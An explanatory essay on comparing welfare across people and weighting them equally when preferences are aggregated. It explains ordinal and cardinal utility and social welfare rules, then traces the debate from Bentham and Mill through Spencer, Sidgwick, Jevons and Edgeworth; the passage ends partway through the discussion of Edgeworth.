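# Comparing the welfare of different people and weighting them equally when preferences are aggregated

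## What has to be compared, and what it means to count people equally

An interpersonal comparison of welfare is a judgment that one person is better off than another, or that one person gains more from a change than another loses. Welfare means how well a person's life or situation goes for that person. Economists and moral philosophers need such comparisons because almost every policy helps some people and harms others. A new runway, for example, makes flights cheaper for travellers but disturbs the sleep of people under the flight path. Anyone who claims that the runway does more good than harm has measured these gains and losses on one scale and decided how much each person counts. Philosophers and economists have disputed both steps since the late eighteenth century, when Jeremy Bentham made the sum of everybody's welfare the test of laws and institutions.

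Some choices can be made without comparing people's welfare. If everyone does better under one option, that option is better, no matter who gains the most. Economists call this the weak Pareto principle. It rarely settles political questions because, as Coakley (2015) observes in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, any real collective change has losers as well as winners.

### Levels and units

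In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Harsanyi (2008) begins with the example of choosing which friend to give a Mozart concert ticket that he cannot use. One thing he would ask is who would enjoy the concert most. This is a unit comparison, which concerns how much people gain or lose. A level comparison concerns who is better off overall. Harsanyi does not need a level comparison to judge who would enjoy the concert most, because a miserable friend who loves Mozart may gain much more from the ticket than a cheerful one who finds Mozart dull.

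The person who is better off can also be the one who would gain more from help. A rich man with an abscessed tooth may well be better off overall than a homeless man with sound teeth, yet an hour of a dentist's time does far more for the rich man. Harsanyi thinks most of the comparisons people make in daily life are of gains and losses.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines level and unit comparisons formally. Let W_Ann(x) be the number that represents Ann's welfare in situation x. A level comparison has the form W_Ann(x) ≥ W_Bo(y), which means that Ann is at least as well off in x as Bo is in y. A unit comparison gives the ratio of a change in Ann's welfare to a change in Bo's, for instance that her gain is three times his loss.

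Economists use "utility" to mean either a number that represents a person's welfare or one that represents only what the person prefers. The two differ whenever people want things that are bad for them or want something for the sake of others.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

Suppose Ann would rather spend a week by the sea than in the mountains, and would rather spend it in the mountains than at home. An ordinal utility function records only that order, so it could assign the three options 3, 2 and 1, or equally well 900, 2 and 1. On an ordinal scale it makes no sense to ask whether Ann prefers the sea to the mountains by more than she prefers the mountains to home.

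A cardinal utility function answers that question, because its numbers also give the ratios of differences within one person's scale. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get such numbers from choices between lotteries. Suppose Ann can have the mountains for certain, or a ticket that gives her the sea with probability p and otherwise leaves her at home. If she is indifferent between the two when p = 0.7, and home is set at 0 and the sea at 100, then the mountains are 70. The step from home to the mountains is a bit more than twice the step from the mountains to the sea. Some critics, including the economist Kenneth Arrow and the philosopher John Rawls, objected that these numbers express only a person's attitude to gambling, which has no moral significance. But the numbers at least have a clear meaning in behaviour.

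Nothing in Ann's choices made home 0 and the sea 100. Home could just as well be 32 and the sea 212, and then the mountains would be 158. These are the Celsius and Fahrenheit readings of the same three temperatures. The ratio of the two steps is 7 to 3 on either scale, and the ratio of steps is all that a cardinal scale carries. In general, if U is a good cardinal utility function for Ann, so is aU + b for any positive a and any b: the number a sets the size of the unit and b sets the position of the zero. It follows that a utility of 0 need not mean the absence of welfare, and that a person at 20 is not "twice as well off" as a person at 10, any more than a day of 20 degrees is twice as hot as a day of 10. (One can give the zero a meaning by an extra assumption, for example by placing it at the line between pleasure and pain. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*,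 treats comparisons with such a line as a further kind, beside levels and units.)

The arbitrary unit and zero of a temperature scale do no harm, because we can work out the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit by putting both thermometers into melting ice and then into boiling water. Ann's and Bo's scales also each have their own unit and zero, but there are no obvious shared reference points for converting between them. Their preferences, even over lotteries, leave a and b free for each of them separately.

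### Ann and Bo

A social welfare function is a rule that turns the utilities of all individuals into one ranking of the options. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) surveys many such rules. The utilitarian rule ranks options by the sum of utilities. The maximin rule ranks them by the utility of whoever is worst off, and is formally related to the principle that Rawls defended in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

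Suppose Ann's utility is 10 from option x and 4 from option y, while Bo's is 3 from x and 8 from y. Option x has the larger sum, 13 against 12. If we double Bo's numbers, he would still make all the same choices, including those between lotteries, but y now has the larger sum, 20 against 16. If we instead add 5 to each of his original numbers, his preferences again stay the same, and x keeps the larger sum, 18 against 17. But maximin, which picks the option where the worst-off person has the most, switches from y to x, because the lowest number in x rises from 3 to 8 while the lowest in y stays at 4.

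| Bo's scale | Bo in x, y | Sum in x, y | Lowest in x, y | Larger sum | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 8 | 13, 12 | 3, 4 | x | y |
| Doubled | 6, 16 | 16, 20 | 6, 4 | y | x |
| Original plus 5 | 8, 13 | 18, 17 | 8, 4 | x | x |

The reason is simple arithmetic. In a choice between x and y, the sum depends only on how Ann's loss of 6 compares with Bo's gain of 5. Adding a constant to Bo's numbers raises both totals by the same amount and drops out. Doubling them turns his gain of 5 into a gain of 10. So sums need comparable units, and do without comparable levels. Worst-off rules need comparable levels, because they have to identify the worst-off person in each option. (Doubling upsets maximin as well, since it moves Bo's levels along with his units.)

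Rules that rank options by the welfare of the worst-off person, such as maximin, don't need comparable units of welfare. If all four original numbers are replaced by their logarithms, their order stays the same, so maximin still picks y. But the utilitarian rule, which picks the option with the largest sum, switches from x to y, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, and 4 × 8 is more than 10 × 3. Someone who knows only who is better off than whom can therefore apply maximin but not the utilitarian rule.

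The two kinds of comparison are partly connected. Harsanyi points out that a person who allows only ordinal utility cannot consistently accept unit comparisons. If Ann's gains can be compared with Bo's, they can also be compared with one another through Bo's, which gives Ann a cardinal scale. He also argues that anyone who accepts cardinal utility and level comparisons must accept unit comparisons. If Ann and Bo can both reach the same two distinct welfare levels, the distance between those levels is the same amount of welfare for both. That distance fixes the conversion rate between their units, just as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the rate between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The argument assumes that two such shared levels exist.

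### Three things that "counting equally" can mean

Most people who want to add up welfare also want to treat people as equals, in the spirit of Bentham's dictum "everybody to count for one". The weakest formal version of this idea is a condition Blackorby and Bossert call anonymity: swapping two people's utilities leaves the value of the outcome unchanged, so 10 for Ann and 3 for Bo is just as good as 3 for Ann and 10 for Bo. Anonymity rules out favouring Ann because she is Ann, but it rules out very little else. The sum and maximin both satisfy it, but so does a rule that counts only the best-off person's utility.

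A fuller idea of equal counting can take at least three forms.

- Equal weighting per unit: the same amount of welfare counts the same, whoever has it.
- Equal weighting per person: each person has the same total influence on the result, however strong his or her preferences.
- Equal shares: each person gets the same amount of the means of welfare, such as money or medical care.

One example shows that they conflict. A council can spend £300 on a bench that gives Ann and Bo 1 unit of welfare each, on a treatment that gives Cal 10 units, or on gifts of £100 to each of the three, which give Ann and Bo 0.4 units each and Cal 4.

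Under equal weighting per unit, the treatment wins with a total of 10, against 4.8 for the gifts and 2 for the bench. Equal weighting per person first requires normalisation, which rescales each person's numbers so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1. The bench then wins with 2, against 1.2 for the gifts and 1 for the treatment. The bench would also win a vote. If the aim is equal shares, the gifts are the best option.

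If everyone has the same amount at stake, a vote is a rough way of maximising total welfare. With two options, the side with more people then also has more welfare to gain. Cal's illness makes the stakes unequal, so a vote would track the total only if each person's vote were weighted in proportion to his or her stake. Setting those weights requires the unit comparison that the vote seemed to avoid.

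Coakley bases one argument for equal weight per person on our ignorance of how much each person has at stake. Ten students each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue string, out of sight. Seven report that their red piece is longer, and three that their blue piece is. With no other evidence, he argues, it is reasonable to believe that the red pieces are longer in total, because nothing justifies giving one student's report more weight than another's. One of the three might have cut an enormous length of blue, but there is no evidence that anyone did. He proposes treating reports about welfare the same way. On this argument, equal weight per person is a way to estimate the total when nobody knows how much each person stands to gain or lose, and it should be abandoned as soon as there is evidence about those amounts, as there plainly is with Cal. People who think that everyone is owed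 an equal say regardless of their stake need a different argument. Coakley also offers a moral ground for his principle, equal concern for everyone's good, but this does not obviously amount to an equal say.

Equal shares do not make people equally well off, because people get different amounts of welfare from the same resources. Harsanyi attributes these differences in ability to derive satisfaction to genes, education and experience. Anyone who defends equal shares therefore has to explain why resources should be equal when their effects on welfare are not. A common answer is that people are responsible for their own tastes, but this is more plausible when someone needs more resources because of a taste for champagne than because of an illness.

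### What the numbers stand for

How hard it is to compare two people's welfare depends on what welfare is. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* holds that one has to choose what to compare before asking whether anyone can compare it. Philosophers usually distinguish three theories of welfare.

If welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain, comparing people's welfare means comparing their experiences, and each person can feel only their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes comparisons as hardest to justify on this view.

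If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, people can apparently be compared on a common scale that runs from 0 for each person's least preferred option to 1 for their most preferred. Suppose one person is content with cheap food and another is satisfied only by caviar. The scale makes them equally well off when both get their most preferred option, but puts the caviar lover far below the other when both eat cheap food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this comparison is fair. The first person may be content with cheap food only because he has never had the chance to want more.

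If welfare consists of objective goods such as health, knowledge and friendship, much of it can be observed, and one can at least compare two people's health or schooling. Rawls took this approach when he defined the worst off by their share of "primary goods", such as income and liberties, instead of their utility. The difficulty is then to decide which goods to include and how much of one offsets a lack of another. List notes that income is easy to compare but may not be what matters morally.

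### Three kinds of doubt

Sceptics about interpersonal comparisons of welfare doubt different things, so the replies to them differ. Better measuring instruments, for example, could help only against the objection that comparisons cannot be verified.

Some hold that comparisons of welfare between people are meaningless. On this view there is no fact about whether Ann's gain is larger than Bo's, so even someone who knew everything about both of them could not say which gain was larger. Arrow took this position in 1951, writing that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning".

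Others accept that there may be a fact about how two people's welfare compares, but deny that anyone could discover it. Suppose that two people make the same choices, show the same expressions and have the same brain activity. The natural hypothesis is that they feel the same, but List argues that the evidence fits equally well with one of them feeling everything a thousand times more strongly. He accepts that observation alone does not settle the matter, but he denies that this makes comparisons impossible. On W. V. Quine's account of language, what people say and do is also compatible with several conflicting translations of their words, and translators rely on conventions to choose between them. Similarly, one can posit a fixed link between some observable sign and utility, and use it to compare people. Harsanyi replies that such judgments can easily be mistaken, especially across cultures,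 but that a mistaken judgment is still meaningful. He concedes that he may have no way to tell whether devotees of a very esoteric abstract art that does not move him enjoy it enormously or deceive themselves. He thinks that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases, which is plausible for decisions about food, pain and shelter but less so for arts budgets.

Another doubt is that comparisons of welfare are really value judgments. *Interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Hammond, 2012) opens with a quotation whose speaker admits that his own comparisons are "more like judgments of value" than judgments of verifiable fact. People can still make comparisons, but an economist who says that taxing the rich to give to the poor would raise total welfare is then partly recommending the transfer, and needs a moral argument for the rate at which he trades one person's loss against another's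 gain.

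## Bentham's dictum and the objections of Spencer and Sidgwick, 1789 to 1879

We know the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one" from John Stuart Mill, who quoted it as Bentham's in chapter 5 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill was explaining the greatest-happiness principle, which holds that the right action or law is the one that produces the most happiness for all concerned. He thought the principle would be meaningless unless one person's happiness, if equal in degree and "with the proper allowance made for kind", counted for exactly as much as another's. He added that the dictum could be written under the principle as "an explanatory commentary".

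### Where the wording comes from

Nobody seems to have found Mill's exact sentence in Bentham's own writings. Crossley, in *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (1990), found only passages that come close. Guidi, in *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* (2008), follows the Bentham scholar James Crimmins, who found a single similarly worded passage in the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*. Mill edited that work as a young man under Bentham's guidance, so he may well have been quoting it from memory.

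The idea, at least, is Bentham's. In his *Plan of Parliamentary Reform* he asks how the happiness of any one member of the community, "high or low, rich or poor", could be a greater or smaller part of the universal happiness than any other member's. In the *Codification Proposal* he asks on what ground one man's happiness could have a stronger claim to regard than another's. Crossley thinks the first remark may be only a point about sums, and the second only a demand for impartial reasoning.

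Ben-David, in *Security, Equality, Impartiality, and Bentham's Dictum* (2012), denies that Bentham meant equal counting as a rule. His evidence is a passage in the *Rationale of Reward* about a burden that someone has to carry, such as an unwanted public office. Each man ought to give way to the interest of all, but each can equally ask that the burden fall on somebody else. With "one man's interest weighing neither more nor less than another's", nobody carries it. Bentham's solution is to divide the burden equally. Where that is impossible, people sometimes draw lots, which he regards as fair but still hard on the loser. Ben-David concludes that equal weight was for Bentham a limitation of the principle of utility, and that Mill turned this limitation into a prescription. This is hard to accept, because the deadlock arises only if every man's interest already has the same weight, and because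 Bentham says in the same discussion that blaming the principle for such cases is like calling book-keeping mischievous because a clerk may leave out entries.

### Bentham's two axioms

Bentham put the idea most explicitly in *Essai sur la représentation*, a manuscript he wrote in French in 1789, at the outbreak of the French Revolution. Élie Halévy published part of it in 1901. Its first "axiom" gives everyone an equal right to all the happiness of which his nature is capable. This is odd language for Bentham, who held that there are no rights without law, and Guidi takes it as a concession to a revolutionary audience. Bentham at once restated the axiom without the word "right", in a form that weights each unit of happiness equally. He imagined a superior being who takes pleasure in people's well-being and has no personal reason to prefer one of them to another. To this being, one person's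 happiness is worth no more than the equal happiness of another, and a greater happiness is worth more in proportion to its size.

The second axiom concerns capacity for welfare, or how much welfare (for Bentham, pleasure and freedom from pain) a person gets from given means. Bentham wrote that since we cannot determine how much happiness different people are capable of, we have to start by assuming that everyone has the same capacity. He conceded that this might not be exactly true, but thought it at least as close to the truth as any other general assumption.

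Guidi finds three grounds for this assumption in Bentham's writings.

- Differences in capacity are hard or impossible to establish. A man knows his own sensibility from within, but can judge another's only from face, gesture and conduct, or from what the other tells him, which Bentham trusted least.
- Equal capacity is the simplest assumption and the best approximation. People differ in which pleasures they feel keenly, and Guidi reads Bentham as expecting these differences to balance out over many people, though Bentham never put it as a law of averages.
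- Legislators cannot work without it. If they had to allow for each person's character and circumstances, Bentham wrote, "it would be impossible to form a single general proposition".

The balancing argument is weaker than it seems. Bentham himself distinguished sensitivity to particular sources of pleasure from sensitivity to pleasure and pain in general. Ann's love of music may well balance Bo's love of food, but if Ann feels everything more keenly than Bo, nothing offsets the difference. Such differences might still average out between two large groups, which is enough for someone drafting a tax law but not for someone choosing between Ann and Bo. The other two grounds are reasons to adopt the assumption in ignorance or for convenience, so they no longer apply when someone can measure the difference without too much difficulty.

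Bentham's case for equality of wealth depends on this assumption. In the *Principles of the Civil Code* he argued that a richer man is happier than a poorer one, but not by as much as he is richer. Each further pound adds less happiness than the one before, so the closer a society comes to equal wealth, the greater its total happiness, other things being equal. Suppose, for example, that Ann and Bo share £100 and that each person's happiness is the square root of his or her share.

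| Ann's and Bo's shares (£) | Ann's happiness | Bo's happiness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 60, 40 | 7.75 | 6.32 | 14.07 |
| 90, 10 | 9.49 | 3.16 | 12.65 |

The equal split produces the largest total happiness. But if Ann got twice as much happiness as Bo from any given sum, giving her £80 and Bo £20 would produce the largest total. Maximising total happiness therefore favours equal shares only when people have the same capacity for happiness.

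Bentham did not recommend equalizing existing fortunes, even on the assumption that people have equal capacities for happiness. He argued that someone who loses property suffers from disappointed expectation as well as from having less, and guessed that losing a quarter of one's fortune takes away more happiness than doubling it would add. Taking property also alarms other owners, and people work less when they fear losing what they earn. He concluded that where security of property and equality conflict, "equality should give way".

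He also drew a conclusion about voting from the second axiom. If everyone has the same desire for happiness, and everyone could judge equally well what promotes it, then the best form of government gives each person one vote. The exceptions he discussed were minors, the insane and, with some hesitation, women, and he based them on doubts about their judgment, not on any smaller capacity for happiness. The assumption of equal capacity thus helps Bentham move from equal weight per unit of happiness to equal weight per person, but it doesn't fully justify that step, because people with equal capacities can still have unequal stakes in a vote, as in Cal's case.

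### Spencer's objection and Mill's appeal to arithmetic

In *Social Statics* (1851), the English philosopher Herbert Spencer attacked the greatest-happiness principle, partly because nobody can say what the greatest happiness is. He wrote that each person has "a different balance of desires", so the conditions that make one person happiest will not do the same for another. On this argument, the phrase "greatest happiness" names the problem without helping to solve it.

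Spencer's other objection was that the principle of utility rests on an earlier principle about rights, and so cannot be the foundation of morality. Utilitarians say that each person's happiness counts, and Spencer thought a legislator should care about everyone's happiness, and care equally, only because each person has an equal right to be happy. In a passage quoted in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2014), he described the ground on which the utilitarians stood as "an adversary's mine", ready to blow up everything they had built on it. Crossley suggests that the word "right" especially appealed to Spencer because Bentham had called non-political rights fictions. He could not have known that Bentham's own manuscript began with an equal right to happiness, because Halévy did not publish it until fifty years later.

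Spencer's alternative foundation, the first principle of his book, is that everyone may claim the fullest liberty to exercise his faculties that is compatible with the same liberty for everyone else.

Mill answered in a footnote to the chapter that contains the dictum. He thought Spencer had misdescribed the assumption. Utilitarians assume that equal amounts of happiness are "equally desirable", whether one person or several people feel them. Mill held that this is the principle of utility itself, not a premise supporting it, because "happiness" and "desirable" mean the same. If the principle presupposes anything, he wrote, it is only that the truths of arithmetic apply to happiness as they do to all other measurable quantities.

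Spencer then wrote to Mill privately, and Mill summarised the letter in the same note. Spencer objected to being taken for an opponent of utilitarianism. He regarded happiness as the ultimate end of morality, but thought that observing the results of conduct was an imperfect guide to it, and that it was better to deduce from the laws of life which actions necessarily produce happiness. Mill replied that he disputed only the word "necessarily". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* also classes him as a utilitarian who equated justice with equal liberty. As Mill reports it, the letter narrows the disagreement to one about method, but does not settle what the principle presupposes.

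Mill is half right on that question. Equal weighting is, as he says, part of the principle and not an extra premise behind it, because without some rule for weighting people there is no total happiness to maximise. He is also right that giving people's happiness equal weight does not give them an equal right to happiness. Suppose one policy gives Ann 10 units of happiness and Bo none, and another gives each of them 4. Counting every unit equally favours the first policy, but if Bo had an equal right to happiness in any ordinary sense, he would have a complaint against it.

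But arithmetic does not justify the addition, because a quantity can be measurable without adding up in the way Mill needs. Two baths of water at 40 degrees hold twice as much water as one, but the water is still at 40 degrees. Arithmetic applies to both volume and temperature, so it does not settle which of them the happiness of separate people resembles, and nobody experiences the sum of Ann's happiness and Bo's.

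The real work is done by Mill's moral claim. If a unit of happiness is equally desirable whoever has it, then moving one unit from Ann to Bo makes the outcome neither better nor worse. By enough such moves we can turn any division of 10 units into any other division of 10 units. All of them must then be equally good, and only the total matters. This is a sound derivation of the sum, but someone who thinks that a unit matters more when it goes to a person who has little will reject its first step. Such a person might add the square roots of people's happiness instead of the happiness itself. The policy that gives Ann 10 and Bo nothing then scores 3.2, and the policy that gives each of them 4 scores 4, so the ranking turns round. Neither calculation contains a mistake in arithmetic. (The first arguments that tried to derive addition from axioms of rational choice came with Harsanyi in the 1950s.)

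Mill's allowance for "kind" makes the appeal to arithmetic even harder to defend. He held that some pleasures, such as those of the intellect, are so superior that people who know both sorts would not give them up for any quantity of the lower. If no quantity of a lower pleasure can match a higher one, the two do not lie on the single scale that arithmetic requires. Guidi points out that people who enjoy higher pleasures would also take absolute priority over those who do not. Mill did not draw this conclusion and wanted to educate everybody, but Guidi considers the conflict with impartiality unsettled.

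### What exactly is everyone to have equally?

Spencer returned to the dictum in *The Data of Ethics* (1879), this time quoting Mill's version. The formula suggested distribution to him, and he thought it had to specify both who receives and what they receive.

Spencer asked whether each person was to have the same share whatever his conduct, with the idle getting as much as the active and criminals as much as the virtuous. If so, he argued, someone had to show that treating good and bad people alike was beneficial. Otherwise, shares had to depend on desert, and the dictum provided no way to determine them.

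Spencer argued that happiness itself cannot be divided and distributed. The material means of happiness can be, and Mill had invited the reading that they should be shared equally by writing that an equal claim to happiness involves "an equal claim to all the means of happiness", within limits set by human life and the general interest. But people differ in age, constitution, activity and taste. What satisfies one person is far too little for another, so some unequal division of the means would produce more happiness than an equal one. Spencer concluded that people can have equal shares only of the conditions under which they pursue happiness. Each should have as much liberty as is compatible with the like liberty of others, and should keep what his own efforts bring him within those limits. On this analysis, Bentham's principle becomes the principle of justice that Bentham had slighted.

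The argument from differing needs works against anyone who defends equal shares as the way to maximize total happiness, as the £80 and £20 example above showed with numbers. But the list of candidates omits the one in Mill's footnote, a rule that each unit of happiness counts equally in the total. This rule does not require anyone to distribute happiness, just as counting votes equally does not require distributing seats equally. It also resolves the question about conduct, because utilitarians can give a thief's happiness full weight and still punish him if punishment prevents more suffering than it causes.

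Spencer himself once reasoned in much this way. He imagined that A acquires something useful by his labour and an impartial spectator divides it equally among A, B, C and D, day after day. One man then does all the work, and the others live from it. Spencer remarked that such impartiality would "quickly be fatal to every one". This objection is about consequences and is close to Bentham's worry about industry. It is an argument against giving people equal shares, but not against giving them equal weight.

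### Sidgwick's tie

The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended utilitarianism but thought that earlier utilitarians had left a gap in it. In *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, he observes that the same quantity of happiness can be distributed among the same number of people in many ways (book IV, chapter 1). The greatest-happiness principle ranks options by total happiness, so it cannot choose, for example, between giving Ann 9 units and Bo 1, and giving them 5 each.

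Sidgwick argues that how a given total of happiness is distributed matters in practice, because we can estimate totals only roughly. If we could measure happiness exactly, we would probably never find two options with precisely the same total, but the rougher our estimates are, the more often two options will look equally good. We then need to know whether one distribution is better than another, so the principle of utility needs a supplement, "some principle of Just or Right distribution". He says most utilitarians have adopted pure equality, as in Bentham's formula. He thinks it is the only principle that needs no special justification, since it must be reasonable to treat any one man like any other if there is no apparent reason to treat him differently.

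Sidgwick's supplement is weaker than Spencer's prior right. It applies only when totals are equal or indistinguishable, so it can never justify giving up a clearly greater total happiness for equality. As Crossley notes, a utilitarian can always cite a larger total as the reason for treating people differently. How often the supplement applies depends on how precisely we can measure happiness. It will seldom be needed if estimates are reliable to within 1 per cent, but it will settle a great many disputes if they are reliable only to within 30 per cent.

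The supplement also requires more information than the principle it completes. Suppose Ann has 20 units of happiness and Bo has 10, and a council can distribute 10 more between them. Equal gains would leave them with 25 and 15. Equal happiness would require giving all 10 to Bo, leaving both with 20. Sidgwick speaks of distributing happiness, which suggests equal happiness, but his appeal to treating people alike could support either. Equalising happiness requires knowing that Ann starts out better off than Bo, a comparison of levels that maximising the sum does not require.

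The philosopher Hastings Rashdall thought that Bentham intended the dictum as such a supplement. In 1907 he imagined a community of a hundred in which twenty-five people could be made four times as happy as each of the hundred would be under an equal distribution. Both distributions give the same total, and Rashdall said that Bentham had put forward the dictum to decide between them. *A Note about Bentham on Equality and about the Greatest Happiness Principle* (1973) rejects this reading and holds that Bentham cared about distribution only as far as it affected the total. That view fits a remark in the 1789 manuscript, where Bentham compares ten units of pleasure spread over ten people with the same ten units spread over five, and says that one might as well let chance decide. Guidi connects the example with the question of population size, so it may not concern a fixed group like Rashdall's,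 but Bentham shows no preference in it for spreading happiness more evenly.

Guidi also doubts that Sidgwick's tie can arise. Suppose everyone has the same capacity for happiness and each further portion of wealth adds less happiness than the last. Then total happiness keeps rising as wealth moves from rich to poor, and reaches its maximum only when everyone is equally well off. In the table above, £50 each is the single best division. A utilitarian, who cares only about the maximum, therefore needs no supplement to choose the equal division. Guidi allows that known differences in psychology could justify an unequal distribution, and Francis Edgeworth revised the dictum on that basis. Without such differences, Guidi concludes, Mill was right to derive equal consideration from the greatest-happiness principle.

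The mathematics is correct given its assumptions, but it applies to fewer cases than Guidi suggests. It requires something that can be divided as finely as one likes. If Ann and Bo would suffer equally from an office that only one of them can hold, the total is the same whoever takes it, and every available outcome is unequal. Equality cannot break that tie either, so drawing lots, as in Bentham's *Rationale of Reward*, is apt. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Crossley cites, makes it a general rule to give people equal chances where neither the total nor equality ranks the options. Most public decisions are also choices among a few options, none of which is the ideal division of all wealth. For example, two sites for a hospital may produce the same total but distribute it very differently.

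Even where money is perfectly divisible, the total changes very little near its maximum. Giving Ann £60 and Bo £40, instead of £50 each, lowers it from 14.14 to 14.07, about half of one per cent. No one could detect such a difference in practice, yet Ann now has over a fifth more happiness than Bo. Sidgwick had in mind just this kind of tie, which results from rough measurement.

The argument does not derive equal weight either. If we counted Ann's happiness double, the largest weighted total would come from giving her £80 and Bo £20, as if her capacity were twice as great. Diminishing returns and equal capacity lead to equal wealth only if we have already decided to count both people's happiness equally. Guidi acknowledges in the conclusion that equal consideration is an ethical principle, which nobody can infer from facts.

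### Sidgwick's narrower reading, and the difficulty of comparing pleasures

In book IV, chapter 3, Sidgwick uses the dictum for a different purpose. Critics such as John Grote had complained that utilitarians must treat a friend and a stranger with the same impartiality. Sidgwick replied, in a passage that Ben-David quotes, that the dictum only makes "the conception of the ultimate end precise", in that one person's happiness counts for as much as another's, if equal in degree, as an element of the general happiness. It is not a rule for how people should distribute their services. Parents who look after their own children first may well produce more happiness than parents who divide their attention among all the children in the town. A utilitarian can approve of this arrangement because the calculation that supports it counts every child's happiness equally.

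Guidi finds the two chapters hard to reconcile, since Sidgwick does not explain how the principle of equality is connected with the principle of utility. The chapters are compatible if we separate two uses of the dictum. As a rule of weighting, it determines what the total is and applies to every choice. As a rule of distribution, we use it to choose among options whose totals we cannot tell apart. Sidgwick limits both uses but rejects neither. He denies that the dictum is a rule of everyday conduct and that equality may override a greater total.

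Sidgwick also has deeper doubts about measurement. In book II he discusses how far one person can learn from others which pleasures are worth having, and finds "striking differences between the feelings produced in different men by similar causes". Plato had argued that the philosopher's life is more pleasant than the sensualist's, because the philosopher has tried both kinds of pleasure and prefers his own. Sidgwick asks how we know that the philosopher does not simply feel the pleasures of the senses weakly. The sensualist may likewise be able to feel the philosopher's pleasures only faintly. The same objection applies to Mill's competent judges, whose preference between two pleasures may show only what those pleasures are like for people like them.

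Sidgwick still thought that we could weigh pleasures and pains at least roughly, and that even rough reasoning should be as accurate as the case allows. But he accepted that maximizing a sum whose elements have no common measure would be "a mathematical absurdity", so any objection to comparing pleasures counts equally against utilitarianism.

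## Unequal capacity for pleasure, from Jevons and Edgeworth to Pigou, 1871 to 1920

Sidgwick doubted that anyone could compare pleasures precisely, but he still meant to add them up. The English economist William Stanley Jevons thought he could do economics without comparing different people's feelings. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871) he wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if it held "in a like ratio in all directions". He concluded that "every mind is thus inscrutable to every other mind". If Bo felt only his pleasures more strongly than Ann does, he would put up with more discomfort to get them, and we could observe that. But if he also felt his pains more strongly in the same proportion, the difference would not show in his choices.

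Jevons's theory of exchange needs only comparisons within one mind. A buyer has enough sugar when a little more would please him exactly as much as keeping the money it costs. Jevons doubted that anyone could conceive of a unit of pleasure, but he thought the theory did not need one, because each person weighs pleasures in his own mind and price lists record the results.

He mostly kept to this rule. He relied on averages over large populations because individuals respond unpredictably when, for example, the price of sugar rises, but he was adding up pounds of sugar rather than feelings. His remark in the same chapter that the beneficial results of free trade are "great and unquestionable" is harder to reconcile with the rule. Free trade made bread cheaper for workers but threatened landowners' rents, so in this verdict Jevons was weighing some people's gains against other people's losses,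 unless he meant only that the nation had become richer. He also praised Bentham's method as thoroughly mathematical and quoted the instruction to sum up one individual's pleasures and pains, but he left out the next instruction, which is to do the same for everyone affected and add the results.

Jevons also argued that nobody needs to compare the feelings of different minds, because people weigh a motive only against other motives of their own. People do weigh motives this way, but that does little to show that such comparisons are unnecessary. A mother's concern for her child's pain is one of her own motives, and to act on it she has to judge how bad the pain is. Levy and Peart (2016), in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*, note that the economist Philip Wicksteed shared Jevons's doubts about whether such comparisons were scientific, yet the people in Wicksteed's models make them without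 difficulty.

### Edgeworth's unit of pleasure

In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), the Irish economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth proposed the common unit that Jevons had thought impossible. He reprinted the essay with small changes in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). *Edgeworth’s exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes his project as an attempt to make utilitarianism an exact science based on evolutionary biology and psychophysics (the experimental study of how sensations depend on stimuli).

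Psychologists such as Gustav Fechner had measured sensations by the smallest difference a person can notice, for example between two weights. Edgeworth used a similar unit for pleasure, the just perceivable increment. To get a quantity of happiness, he multiplied the number of increments above zero by the time they last and the number of people who feel them. If Ann enjoys a concert at 6 increments for two hours, she gets 12 units, as much as four people get in total from an hour at 3 increments each. Counting people was "an affair of census" and measuring time "an affair of clockwork", but he admitted that intensity was difficult to measure. He imagined a "hedonimeter", a machine that would plot the height of a person's pleasure from moment to moment, so that the area under the curve would give the person's happiness. Nobody had such a machine, but he thought we could often reach useful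 conclusions just by knowing which of two quantities was larger.

Edgeworth argued that all just perceivable increments of pleasure are equal because, if someone preferred one to another, the preferred one would have to contain more pleasure. It would then consist of at least two increments, and so would not be just perceivable. He did not claim that this was a proof. Even if the argument works, it applies only within one mind, because nobody can experience both Ann's increment and Bo's and prefer one. Edgeworth simply extended the axiom to different people by assuming that an increment has the same value whoever feels it.

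Edgeworth defended comparing increments of pleasure between people by arguing that a man who compares his own pleasures at different times faces the same kind of difficulty. He conceded that we only infer other people's increments, but thought that many rough measurements could make up for this. Averaging removes errors that fall on both sides of the truth, but this does not answer Jevons, because if Bo feels everything a thousand times more strongly than Ann, every measurement based on his behaviour misses this in the same direction. The number of increments a person notices may also not measure how much pleasure he feels. A trained wine taster notices more differences than a novice, but he may simply be better at telling wines apart.

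### Every increment to count for one

Edgeworth, as quoted by Guidi, replaced Bentham's dictum "everybody to count for one" with "every just perceivable increment of pleasure to count for one". The two principles lead to different results when people differ in their capacity for pleasure, though Mill had treated them as equivalent. Bentham had assumed that people have the same capacity.

Edgeworth defined one person as having a greater capacity for happiness than another if he gets more pleasure from any given amount of means (chiefly wealth) and also gets more additional pleasure from any given increase in them. The second condition determines who should get more money. Suppose that Ann, who is cheerful by nature, gets 12 + √m units of happiness from £m, while Bo gets 2√m. Ann is happier than Bo at every income up to £100, but each further pound adds twice as much to his happiness as to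 hers at the same income, so the largest total requires giving more to Bo. Edgeworth recognised that such cases were possible, since people who enjoy the "higher pleasures" might be happy on very little, while sensual people might gain more from extra wealth.

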